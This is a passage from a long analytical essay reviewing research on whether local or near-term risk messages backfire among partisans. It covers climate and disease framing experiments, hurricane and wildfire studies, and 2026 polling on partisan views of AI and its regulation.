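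When the page blamed humans, people with little concern for nature were more willing to help with conservation if it placed the disease in the next ten years. The difference from the near version was 0.55 points on the same scale from 1 to 6. In this group, 63% of those who read the distant version blamed humans more than animals, compared with 36% of those who read the near version, though this difference narrowly missed significance. People with a lot of concern for nature responded about equally to the two versions.

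This study compared near and distant directly, which the Lyme disease paper did not, and its result points the same way. But it gives no evidence of backfire. The near page that blamed humans did no worse than the pages that blamed animals, even among people who cared little about nature. Across the whole sample, no group that read a page differed significantly from the control group in willingness to help with conservation. The researchers then left the control group out of their main analysis, so the study can't show whether the near page lowered anyone's willingness or the distant page raised it.

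The study also doesn't replicate the party difference, because the researchers used party only as a control variable. Only 84 people read the near page that blamed humans and 63 read the distant one, and those with little concern for nature were a fraction of each group. The disease threatened wildlife, and only 19% of participants had heard of it. A deer disease happening today probably wouldn't feel much more relevant to most readers than one expected within ten years, so something other than personal relevance may have produced the difference.

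### Ninety-nine people in Vermont

In *Local is not always better*, Schoenefeld and McCauley (2015) tested geographic nearness in a Vermont experiment that a later team followed up in Texas. They recruited 99 residents through emails, advertisements, social media and community groups, and first asked them to rate the importance of 56 values. Thirty people then read a local text about the effects of climate change in Vermont and New England, 27 read a global one, and 39 read nothing about climate change. The researchers couldn't assign the other three to a group.

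Overall, neither text changed how important people thought climate change was, how willing they were to act or how much they supported climate policy. But the local text's effect varied with people's self-enhancing values, which Schoenefeld and McCauley measured by how much weight people gave to power, meaning things like status and control over others. The more people valued power, the worse the local text's effect was compared with no text.

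| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the local text on someone with average values | Change in that effect for each extra point on the power scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of climate change | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | −0.53 (±0.41) |
| Willingness to act | 0 to 3 | −0.07 | −0.28 (±0.20) |
| Support for climate policy | 1 to 5 | −0.15 | −0.45 (±0.37) |

By these figures, the local text lowered the importance that people one point above average on power placed on climate change by 0.43 points, their willingness to act by 0.35 and their policy support by 0.60. By the same figures, it raised the three measures by 0.63, 0.21 and 0.30 respectively among people one point below average. If the pattern is real, a local message would backfire with part of the audience while helping with the rest.

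The researchers had predicted that people who valued power would respond best to the local text, because it appealed to self-interest. They suggest that stories of actual damage nearby may instead have threatened these readers' sense of control, leading them to protect it by playing down the problem. Dislike of taxes is a less likely explanation here than in Hart and Nisbet's study, because Schoenefeld and McCauley removed the word "tax" from their policy questions wherever they could.

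A sample of 99 people can't support a strong conclusion, and the result depends on fewer than that. The slope for the local text comes mostly from how power related to the answers of the 30 people who read it. Even if two traits are unrelated, their correlation will fall between −0.36 and +0.36 in 95% of samples of 30 people. If power scores followed a bell curve, only about five of the 30 would have been more than one standard deviation above average.

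The researchers also began with four value scales and dropped two that predicted nothing. Four scales, two texts and three outcomes allow 24 tests of whether values changed a text's effect, and some are likely to look significant by chance. The local text's effect depended on how much people valued power for all three outcomes, which is somewhat reassuring. But people who think climate change is important also tend to support climate policy, so the three results are closer to one finding than to three.

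The study doesn't establish that nearness was the cause either. It compared each text with no text, and the effect of the global text also became more negative as people valued power more, though less steeply and not significantly. Schoenefeld and McCauley rightly call for a much broader group of participants before anyone relies on the result, because a surprising finding from so few people is a poor reason to change a campaign.

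### Skeptics who expected a backfire

Larger experiments have produced very different results. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues asked people to predict how climate news would affect skeptics, then tested the predictions.

The researchers started with 3.6 million news articles that mentioned climate change or global warming. Over several rounds, they narrowed these to the 60 that raters thought most likely to persuade someone who doubted climate change. Another 795 people predicted how these articles would affect different kinds of readers. People worried about climate change expected almost no effect on skeptics. Skeptics expected the articles to backfire strongly, moving other skeptics 0.52 standard deviations further against climate action.

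The researchers then recruited 1,000 American skeptics and had two-thirds of them read one of the 60 articles. The rest read an article on an unrelated subject, such as space exploration, which serves the same purpose as giving them no message. The researchers registered their plan in advance and kept 935 people in the analysis.

The climate articles raised skeptics' belief that climate change is serious and urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move about 9 people in 100 past a given point near the middle of a scale. Even the 35 articles that both skeptics and advocates had expected to backfire raised belief by about as much as the others. The predictions also didn't help identify which articles would work best. A campaigner who asks a focus group of skeptics how people like them will react could therefore easily reject a message that works.

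Although the articles changed beliefs, on average they had no effect on support for climate policies, willingness to change personal behavior or donations to environmental groups. Tohidi and colleagues point out that most of the articles described the harm and included little about what to do. They also suggest that skeptics may prefer inaction, in which case better information about the problem won't change what they want done.

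Either way, these skeptics could accept more of the problem without supporting the remedy any more than before. Any solution aversion was too weak to cancel the articles' effect, though it might have been stronger if the articles had ended by calling for a carbon tax.

An average gain could hide a backfire among the most committed skeptics, so the researchers divided participants into weak and strong skeptics, a split they had not planned in advance. Belief rose in both groups, but by less among strong skeptics, whose policy support did not change while that of weak skeptics rose. Strong skeptics also reported slightly more negative emotion after reading, which might be the beginning of resistance, but they did not become less concerned.

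The effects might be smaller outside an experiment. Tohidi and colleagues removed the news outlets' names, so skeptics couldn't dismiss an article because of its publisher. In ordinary life, people who doubt climate change may not choose to read such articles at all. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The articles varied in subject, and some stressed urgency or local effects, but the researchers did not test whether these articles worked better or worse than the others.

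The researchers compare their result with a meta-analysis of 76 experiments on climate attitudes, which found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. In the Lyme disease experiment, Republicans' willingness to conserve nature fell by about 0.53 standard deviations, an effect more than six times as large and in the opposite direction. It would be surprising if a few words about timing had so large an effect.

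### Guns, wages and the death penalty

In the three experiments mentioned in the opening section, Guess and Coppock asked people for their views beforehand, so they could look separately at those who were about to read something they disagreed with. (The participant numbers below follow *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of corrections that leaves the conclusions unchanged.)

The first experiment took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, during a heated national argument about guns. The researchers divided 2,122 Americans into three groups. One saw graphs suggesting that gun control saves lives, another saw graphs suggesting that it increases deaths, and the third saw neither. Opponents of gun control who saw evidence for it became no more opposed, and if anything slightly less so. Supporters who saw evidence against it became 7 to 8 percentage points less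 likely to want stricter laws.

In the second, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos in favor of an increase ended up 0.77 points more supportive, on a seven-point scale, than opponents who watched one on each side. They were about 0.4 points more supportive than opponents who watched videos that took no position.

The third, with 686 people, revisited a famous 1979 study in which students who supported or opposed the death penalty read mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Both camps reported becoming more extreme. Because all the students read mixed evidence, the study couldn't show the effect of evidence for or against the death penalty. Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people read. Reading two studies that found less crime, rather than two that found no deterrent effect and more crime, raised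 belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven in both camps.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates went in the direction of the evidence. The exception was small and well within the range of chance. The researchers looked for backfire by party, ideology, strength of opinion and how much people cared about the issue, and found none. In the two experiments with a follow-up survey, the effects had weakened but not disappeared after at least ten days.

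These results don't rule out backfire in some people, because an average gain among gun control opponents could hide individuals who moved the other way. Guess and Coppock checked whether the answers became more spread out, as they would if people reacted in opposite directions. They found little sign of this for guns or the death penalty. The wage videos did spread opinions somewhat, but that would also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

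Bayes and colleagues found no backfire even when they induced a motive to reject the message. That counts against the idea that backfire is common but experiments usually fail to provoke it, for instance because people who read graphs in an online survey have no strong reason to resist them.

Guess and Coppock do cite cases where others found backfire. In one, correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people who were averse to vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and the same researchers later found this again with a different vaccine. Another well-known study, from 2010, reported that correcting political falsehoods could strengthen belief in them, but when other researchers ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues, they found backfire in only one.

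### What the large studies imply about the small ones

If real backfires are rare, a larger share of the reported ones will be false alarms. Suppose a real backfire exists in 5 of every 100 audiences that researchers test, and that small studies detect a real one 20% of the time. They will find one of the five. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone will produce an apparent backfire in 2.5% of the other 95 audiences, which is about two more. On these invented figures, only about 30% of the backfires that small studies report would be real:

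(5 × 0.20) / (5 × 0.20 + 95 × 0.025) = 1 / 3.4 ≈ 0.30

Researchers will do better than this if they correctly predict, in advance and for a good reason, which audience will show a backfire. They will do worse if they try several traits until one yields a backfire, because each trait adds another chance of a false positive. The Lyme disease result therefore deserves more trust than the Vermont one, since Roh and colleagues expected a backfire among Republicans, while Schoenefeld and McCauley expected the opposite of what they found.

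The large experiments have a gap of their own, which is that none of them varied nearness. They make it unlikely that a near message backfires merely because its audience disagrees with it, but they don't test the specific combination in the Lyme disease study, where a risk was both present today and the fault of people. Nobody needs a very large study to test that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between the near and distant pages, about half of what Roh and colleagues found, the number of Republicans needed for each page is roughly

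2 × (2.8 × 1.17 / 0.3)² ≈ 240,

where 1.17 is the standard deviation of the conservation scale. The original had about 45. With a third group of 240 Republicans who read nothing, the same experiment could also show whether the near page really leaves them less willing to act than no page at all.

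## Partisan responses to extreme weather close to home

A hurricane that floods the house makes a danger feel much nearer than a few changed words on a page about Lyme disease. If nearness can override partisanship, Republicans and Democrats who have lived through the same storm or fire should agree more about climate change than those who have not. Bayes and colleagues reviewed the research and found little evidence that extreme weather brings the parties together for long or that it generally pushes them further apart.

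### Noticing, attributing and accepting a remedy

People can't tell by looking at a flood whether climate change made it worse. For the flood to lead someone to support climate policy, they have to notice that something unusual and dangerous has happened, attribute it to climate change and accept the proposed remedy. Their politics can affect each step separately, and moderate differences add up, as these invented figures illustrate.

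| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 90% | 80% |
| Attribute it to climate change, among those who notice | 80% | 50% |
| Accept a carbon tax, among those who attribute | 80% | 50% |
| Take all three steps | 58% | 20% |

In this example, the parties are only 10 points apart in noticing the danger but 38 points apart by the last step. Supporting a flood wall takes fewer steps, because a wall keeps water out whatever caused the rain. If 90% of the people in each party who notice the danger accept a wall, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans will support one, a gap of 9 points.

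### Whether people notice the danger

Whether people report extreme weather depends partly on their opinions. According to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans who have faced extreme weather see a link* (2022), Democrats were more likely than Republicans in the same region to say that their community had experienced severe weather. Regions are large, so some of these Democrats may have had worse weather. But Bayes and colleagues describe a study of rural households in Bangladesh in which people who believed droughts had become more common also overestimated how many there had been. On the American Gulf Coast, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats about future sea levels, even after researchers accounted for how vulnerable their homes were.

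Extreme weather draws people's attention to climate change for a while. On Twitter, discussion of climate change rose by 80% in regions hit by major hurricanes, then quickly fell back. In the United States, people in Republican areas also pay more attention to climate change after extreme weather, but still less than people in Democratic areas.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* describes how Long, Chen and Rohla used location data from 2.7 million smartphones to study whether people acted on warnings about three hurricanes in 2016 and 2017. They inferred each owner's home from the phone's location at night, and the owner's likely vote from the precinct's results in the 2016 presidential election. They counted people as evacuees if they spent more than 24 hours at least 100 meters from home.

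Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida on September 10, 2017, 45% of likely Clinton voters evacuated, compared with 34% of likely Trump voters. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points when researchers compared people from different precincts who lived within the same 150-meter square and so faced almost the same danger. Differences in income or education did not explain the gap.

On September 5, the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that hurricane warnings served to spread panic and advance a climate change agenda. In the two days before the broadcast, likely Trump and Clinton voters evacuated at about the same rate. The researchers also found no partisan gap for Hurricane Matthew in 2016 or for Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas a couple of weeks before Irma.

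The equal rates before the broadcast are weak evidence that Limbaugh caused the gap, because Irma was still most of a week away and probably few people had left. The earlier hurricanes are better evidence, but they differed from Irma in other ways, and Scientific American reports only that skepticism spread by conservative commentators may have been to blame. The study also measured how people responded to National Hurricane Center watches and warnings and did not consider local evacuation orders, so it doesn't show that Trump voters were more likely to defy an order to leave.

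In two of the three hurricanes, people facing immediate danger did not divide by party. In the third, a partisan gap appeared after a prominent party cue, and the nearness of the danger did not prevent it.

This is hard to reconcile with Kahan's account, which predicts that people will judge a risk accurately when they can act to protect themselves from it. Perhaps people tried to judge the risk accurately but trusted different sources. A listener who had relied on Limbaugh for years could sincerely conclude that the forecast was exaggerated, much as Ben discounted the AI company's warning.

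### Whether they blame climate change

People who agree about the damage can still disagree about its cause. In a survey in Pittsburgh, Democrats and other residents perceived similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats were more likely to attribute the flooding to climate change. Zanocco, Boudet and colleagues (2018) studied four counties hit by tornadoes or wildfires and found that liberals and conservatives reported similar levels of harm, but liberals attributed the severity of the event to climate change significantly more. How close people lived to the event was unrelated to their views on climate change.

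The gap between conservatives and liberals shows that politics is connected to how people explain a disaster, but it does not show which side is reasoning badly. The researchers had chosen events that scientists could not confidently link to climate change, such as tornadoes in Kentucky and Mississippi. A conservative who did not blame climate change for a tornado may therefore have been closer to the science than a liberal neighbor who did.

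Many Republicans link the extreme weather they experience to climate change. Pew Research Center found in 2022 that most Americans who had faced extreme weather, Republicans included, saw a link. Its *Americans’ Extreme Weather Policy Views and Personal Experiences*, a survey of 8,638 adults in May 2024, again found that majorities of those who had experienced extreme weather saw one.

However, Bayes and colleagues cite evidence that Republican voters punish officials who link natural disasters to climate change and consider them less competent to handle the next disaster. A politician who mentions climate change during a flood may be giving voters a party cue, even if she doesn't intend to.

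This step could be easier for some harms from AI. If criminals clone a child's voice to steal money from a grandparent, the family will know that AI was involved. They may still blame the criminals and see no reason to worry about AI in general.

### Three hurricanes

Findings are mixed on whether living through a hurricane changes people's views on climate change. Usry, Husser and Sparks surveyed registered voters in North Carolina about Hurricane Florence. Republicans who had been most threatened by the storm and had suffered power cuts, flooding or wind damage were more likely than other Republicans to say that climate change threatened the state, which put them closer to Democrats on average. But among the most educated and politically committed Republicans, those who had experienced the storm were more skeptical about climate change than those who had not.

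Bayes and colleagues write that these committed Republicans "grew more skeptical", but a comparison between affected and unaffected voters cannot establish that change, because the two groups may have differed before the storm. The result also depends on a subgroup of one party in one state. It resembles the claim that the most numerate partisans are the most biased, which has mostly failed to replicate, so it needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a rule.

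A better design compares people's views before and after a storm. Arias and Blair (2024), in *In the Eye of the Storm*, were already running a survey in Florida, Louisiana, Texas and North Carolina when Hurricane Ian struck Florida on September 28, 2022. The storm killed 155 people and displaced more than 50,000. To estimate its effect, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in places the storm hit) − (change in places it spared)

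Suppose average concern rises from 5.0 to 5.8 in the places the storm hit and from 5.0 to 5.3 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the storm is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. Subtracting the 0.3 removes changes that happened everywhere, such as the effect of national news coverage. The method assumes that both sets of places would have changed by the same amount without the storm.

In the counties that Hurricane Ian hit hardest, people became more likely to believe that humans cause climate change and more supportive of costly climate policies. These effects lasted at least a month and appeared across party lines. Political Science Now's *Climate Crises Catalyzes Climate Action Opportunities, Briefly* notes that belief in climate science rose even among Republicans, and that support for climate policy rose most among people on low incomes. The effects had disappeared by the time Arias and Blair surveyed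 people again in March 2023.

This is the best evidence that a nearby disaster can raise concern in both parties without a partisan backfire. It does not show that the parties converge, because the gap between them stays the same if both move by the same amount.

Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 250 people in September 2024, seems to have had no such effect. The University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* describes a survey of 1,155 Americans, conducted a month before the storm and again immediately afterward. Their views on climate change, their concern about extreme weather and their plans to vote for politicians who favored stricter climate policy did not change, even in the affected areas. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was much larger than any difference between affected and unaffected areas.

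Asking the same people twice is an advantage because a survey that interviews different people after a hurricane may miss those who have lost their homes or electricity, making its respondents less comparable to those interviewed before. But the Helene survey included people far from the storm and possibly few whose homes it had damaged, whereas Arias and Blair found their effects in severely affected counties.

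The Gothenburg researchers suggest another reason for the null result. Helene struck five weeks before a presidential election, and news coverage may have focused more on how politicians and institutions were handling the crisis than on climate change. If so, many people may never have connected the hurricane to climate change, however much it frightened them.

### Votes and opinions after wildfires

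In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied the last step, accepting a remedy, by examining votes on costly climate-related ballot measures in California. Living within 5 kilometers of a recent wildfire raised support by 5 to 6 percentage points, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometers. It was concentrated in areas that voted Democratic and almost absent in areas dominated by Republicans.

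Votes are more convincing than answers to a questionnaire, because the measures would have cost people money. But ballots are secret, so the researchers could see only how areas had voted, and an area's total can hide opposite movements by its residents. Suppose a Democratic area contains 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, and a Republican area the reverse. Suppose also that a nearby fire raises support by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4.3 points among Republicans, wherever they live. The change in each area is then

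Democratic area: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4.3 ≈ 5.7 points

Republican area: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4.3 ≈ 0 points.

These invented figures, which include a backfire among Republicans, roughly reproduce the published pattern. The same pattern would appear if Republicans ignored the fires everywhere and Democrats in Republican areas ignored them too, perhaps because few of their neighbors talked about climate change. The voting data don't show which explanation is right.

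*Baptism by Wildfire* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combined individuals' survey answers with the locations of fires and smoke. The survey had 1,042 respondents, according to Stanford News. It asked about measures to help people live with wildfires, such as using public money to upgrade properties or buy insurance. In LSE's *Californians don't see the need to adapt to wildfires* (2021), the researchers report that Republicans were more supportive of these measures the more fires they had experienced within 10 miles of home. Support among Democrats and independents hardly varied with the number of fires, so the parties were closer together where there had been more fires.

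Smoke did not have this effect, and may have slightly widened the divide. Smoke travels far, so people may breathe it for a week without thinking that a fire could reach their house.

The survey makes a general backfire among Republicans seem less likely, but it doesn't contradict the voting study, because the two covered different remedies. Hazlett and Mildenberger looked at measures tied to climate and the environment, while Hui and colleagues asked about protection from future fires, which a Republican can support without believing that climate change contributed to earlier ones.

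### Feeling harmed and choosing a remedy

Climate researchers call this kind of protection "adaptation" and efforts to limit climate change, such as cutting emissions, "mitigation". In their abstract, Bayes and colleagues conclude that people who believe extreme weather is harming them are more likely to support adaptation specifically, whatever they have actually experienced. The studies they cite are more mixed. One, on wildfires in the American West, found that people who reported being affected were more willing to pay for mitigation, while people who lived near the fires were more willing to pay for adaptation in their own area.

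A 2019 survey by Zanocco and colleagues, as described by Oregon State University, found a connection with support for mitigation too. It covered about 1,600 people in ten American communities where extreme weather had killed at least four people. Liberals supported climate policies however much harm they reported, while conservatives were more supportive if they reported more harm. The policies included renewable energy projects and tax rebates for saving energy, which are easier for a conservative to accept than a carbon tax.

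Neither people's distance from the event nor more objective measures of its damage predicted their support. This is puzzling because the university also says that the harm people reported generally matched news reports and government records. The objective measures may have been too crude, since two neighbors can live equally close to a tornado that destroys only one of their houses. Or conservatives who already favored climate policy may have been more willing to describe themselves as harmed. The researchers had no record of anyone's views before the disaster, so they couldn't tell whether feeling harmed had changed those views.

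The same uncertainty affects a finding from the pandemic. In *Personal hardship narrows the partisan gap in COVID-19 and climate change responses*, Constantino, Cooperman and colleagues used three national surveys from 2020 and found that Republicans and Democrats who had had bad experiences with COVID-19 differed less in their responses to it. But the study compared different people at one time, and someone who takes a virus seriously may also be more likely to count an illness as a bad experience.

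If nearness does increase support for adaptation more than for mitigation, solution aversion is an obvious explanation, but not the only one. Conservatives object to carbon taxes and regulation but not to a stronger levee, so fear of the next flood can lead them to support the levee. However, people can also support adaptation without attributing the flood to climate change, and its benefits go to those who live nearby. Either of these differences from mitigation could produce the same result without solution aversion.

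The California survey is slight evidence against solution aversion. Republicans who had seen more fires near home were more in favor of spending public money on private houses, even though this is not a free-market policy. Perhaps they objected less to government spending when it might protect them, or perhaps they never saw fire protection as the kind of spending their party opposes.

These studies mostly measure whether people support a remedy. They can show that extreme weather close to home raises support less when people dislike the remedy, but not that disliking the remedy makes people deny the danger.

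A more useful survey would ask people who had and had not been through a disaster about two less typical remedies, an adaptation measure that many Republicans dislike, such as a ban on building near the coast, and a mitigation measure that many of them like, such as help for nuclear power. If Republicans object to the remedy itself, experience of a flood should increase their support for nuclear power more than for the building ban. If they object to attributing floods to climate change, it should increase their support for the ban more, because the ban makes sense to anyone who expects another flood.

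The difference matters to campaigners because people may already feel the danger. Campaigners can argue for a flood wall without mentioning climate change, but they have to mention it to argue for lower emissions. Similarly, a message about AI scams that target families might win support for better fraud protection at banks but do little to build support for limits on how companies develop AI.

### Who lives in the path of the storm

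People do not end up living on a coast at random. If Republicans who doubt climate change are more willing to buy houses there, the Republicans who experience floods will be unusually skeptical before any flood happens. Bayes and colleagues cite evidence that ownership of at-risk homes reflects beliefs about sea levels.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that worried Republicans score 6 for concern and unworried ones score 2. On the coast 80% are unworried, and inland 80% are worried. Before a flood, the averages are

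coast: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8

inland: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

If a flood then raises the concern of everyone on the coast by one point, to an average of 3.8, a researcher who arrives afterward will find flooded Republicans 1.4 points less concerned than the others. The researcher may report a backfire even though the flood made every one of them more concerned. Sorting can also work the other way. If the most frightened people move away after a disaster, a survey of those who remain will underestimate how much it frightened residents.

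Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same place or the same people at different times, as the studies of wildfire votes and of Hurricanes Ian and Helene did. A hurricane's exact path is close to random, even though people choose whether to live on the coast. But these comparisons can't separate the effects of the storm itself from the effects of things that come with it, such as relief money, visits from politicians and news coverage. According to Political Science Now, the effects of Ian faded particularly among people who had received federal aid. The aid may have reassured them, or they may have differed from other victims to begin with.

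## How far opinion on AI follows party and attitudes to technology

Identity-protective cognition can make Republicans resist a warning about AI only if they know that people on their side aren't supposed to believe it. Americans who follow politics even loosely know where each party stands on climate change. On AI, members of Congress have mostly taken sides, but voters have divided later and less sharply. In several polls from 2026, most Republicans said that AI is moving too fast or needs more regulation.

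### Concern about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2023. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that concern among all adults changed little over the same period, from 52% to 50%, while the two parties moved in opposite directions. Overall concern returned to 52% in June 2026.

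Later polls differ on whether Democrats are now more worried. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI is for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) includes a question on how serious the risks are. Labow (2026) reports on views of the pace of development in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, written for the polling center AP-NORC.

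| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The surveys' results differ partly because "somewhat risky" is much easier to agree with than "very serious". But if worry followed a bell curve of the same width in each party, a gap of 53% to 29% on "very serious" would imply a gap of about 95% to 84% on "somewhat risky". The Wisconsin survey found almost no gap, so the surveys must also differ in some other way, such as in whom they reached. Most likely, nearly everyone in both parties sees some risk, and Democrats now tend to think it is more severe.

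Fewer polls cover catastrophe. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a YouGov survey from March 2026, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question didn't specify AI. In a Politico poll from September that did, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, a share too large to come from one party. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that the same respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and that Trump voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead.

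### AI companies and regulation

Opinions of AI companies have changed along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies by reputation. In 2024, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two years later, the gap was 12 points. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. (The newspaper's remark that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of AI companies doesn't follow from these figures.)

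Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute may have offset the industry's general drift toward Republicans, but Anthropic was new to the poll, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

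Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence in companies and in the government:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

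The change in the second row probably has little to do with AI. Each party's supporters trust the government more when their own side runs it, and the presidency changed hands between the two surveys. Control of government may also affect attitudes to AI itself. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion with automated daily surveys, found that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats in December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge.

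Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey from February and March in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), published in October, found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The questions were worded differently, so the smaller gap in the second survey doesn't show that the parties are converging.

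Democrats and Republicans are closer still on general aims. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

The parties divide much more when a question names their leaders. When the Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center treats it as a sign of how little AI has polarized people. But it is much larger than the 24-point gap on whether there is too little regulation. A campaigner who mentions a politician could lead people to answer a question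 about AI out of party loyalty.

Republicans don't automatically adopt Trump's position, though. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure about it.

Neither party has a clear lead on AI. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. The same voters wanted Democrats to control the House by a similar margin, 51% to 39%, so the AI result may show only that Democrats were popular that month. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats on AI, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

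### Party cues from Washington and the media

Politicians have divided much further. In 2024, House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, all of whom endorsed its 85 recommendations. In June 2026, NOTUS published *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, for which the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive toward AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. Mathur admits that the sorting was subjective, but she asked every member to check it and changed some labels in response.

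A Republican voter who wanted to follow the party line on AI regulation would have had trouble working out what it was. Trump gave the clearest cue by opposing strict regulation from the start of his second term. House Republicans then tried to block most state and local AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025. Republican leaders later failed again to pass such a block, known as preemption. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Trump responded with an executive order calling for a national framework with only a minimal burden on AI companies. In June 2026, however, he signed another order that added some oversight.

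Some prominent Republicans reject deregulation. Senator Josh Hawley has called AI a threat to the working man. The Institute for Family Studies, which employs Toscano and Stone, has campaigned against preemption. Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 people drew heavily on Republican states. In its national sample, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI.

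Democrats are also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) cites the bill as a sign that AI is becoming a subject of party conflict. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* contrasts such sweeping proposals with those of Democrats who prefer to compromise. When Mathur contacted members about her list, anxious aides objected that "critical" was too simple a label for their Democratic bosses, and she moved about a dozen of these members to other categories. Campaign money may be one reason for their caution. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI interests were spending a tremendous amount on the 2026 elections and that this affected members of Congress.

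Conservative media do cover AI as a risk. Hansen's *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (2026) found that Fox News coverage since the release of ChatGPT mostly presented AI risk as a threat from China, as overreach by the left, or as something for individuals to manage. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* found that some conservative commentators call AI an existential threat while others want it to keep growing. Media Matters is a left-leaning watchdog, but this finding goes against the simple claim that the right favors AI. Its writer Ilana Berger also describes Fox hosts blaming opposition to data centers on "far-left activists". A study covered in PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* found more negative sentiment about AI in liberal outlets than in conservative ones.

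A regular Fox viewer may therefore already think AI is dangerous as a weapon for China or a tool of the left. A warning that AI could harm the viewer's family is compatible with both beliefs, but a call to slow down American companies conflicts with them because the viewer has heard that slowing down means losing to China.

### How AI bills became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four things that may lead the parties to start disagreeing on an issue: how people define the problem, what policy they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates behind several early state laws.

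Among the legislators surveyed, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's expertise in AI. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey took part, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, also found that local officials were more divided by party on policy than on AI's likely effects.

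The debates show what set off the disagreement:

| State law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to information about how it works | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interview videos | Notice to applicants and their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, an amendment on AI in hiring | Employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
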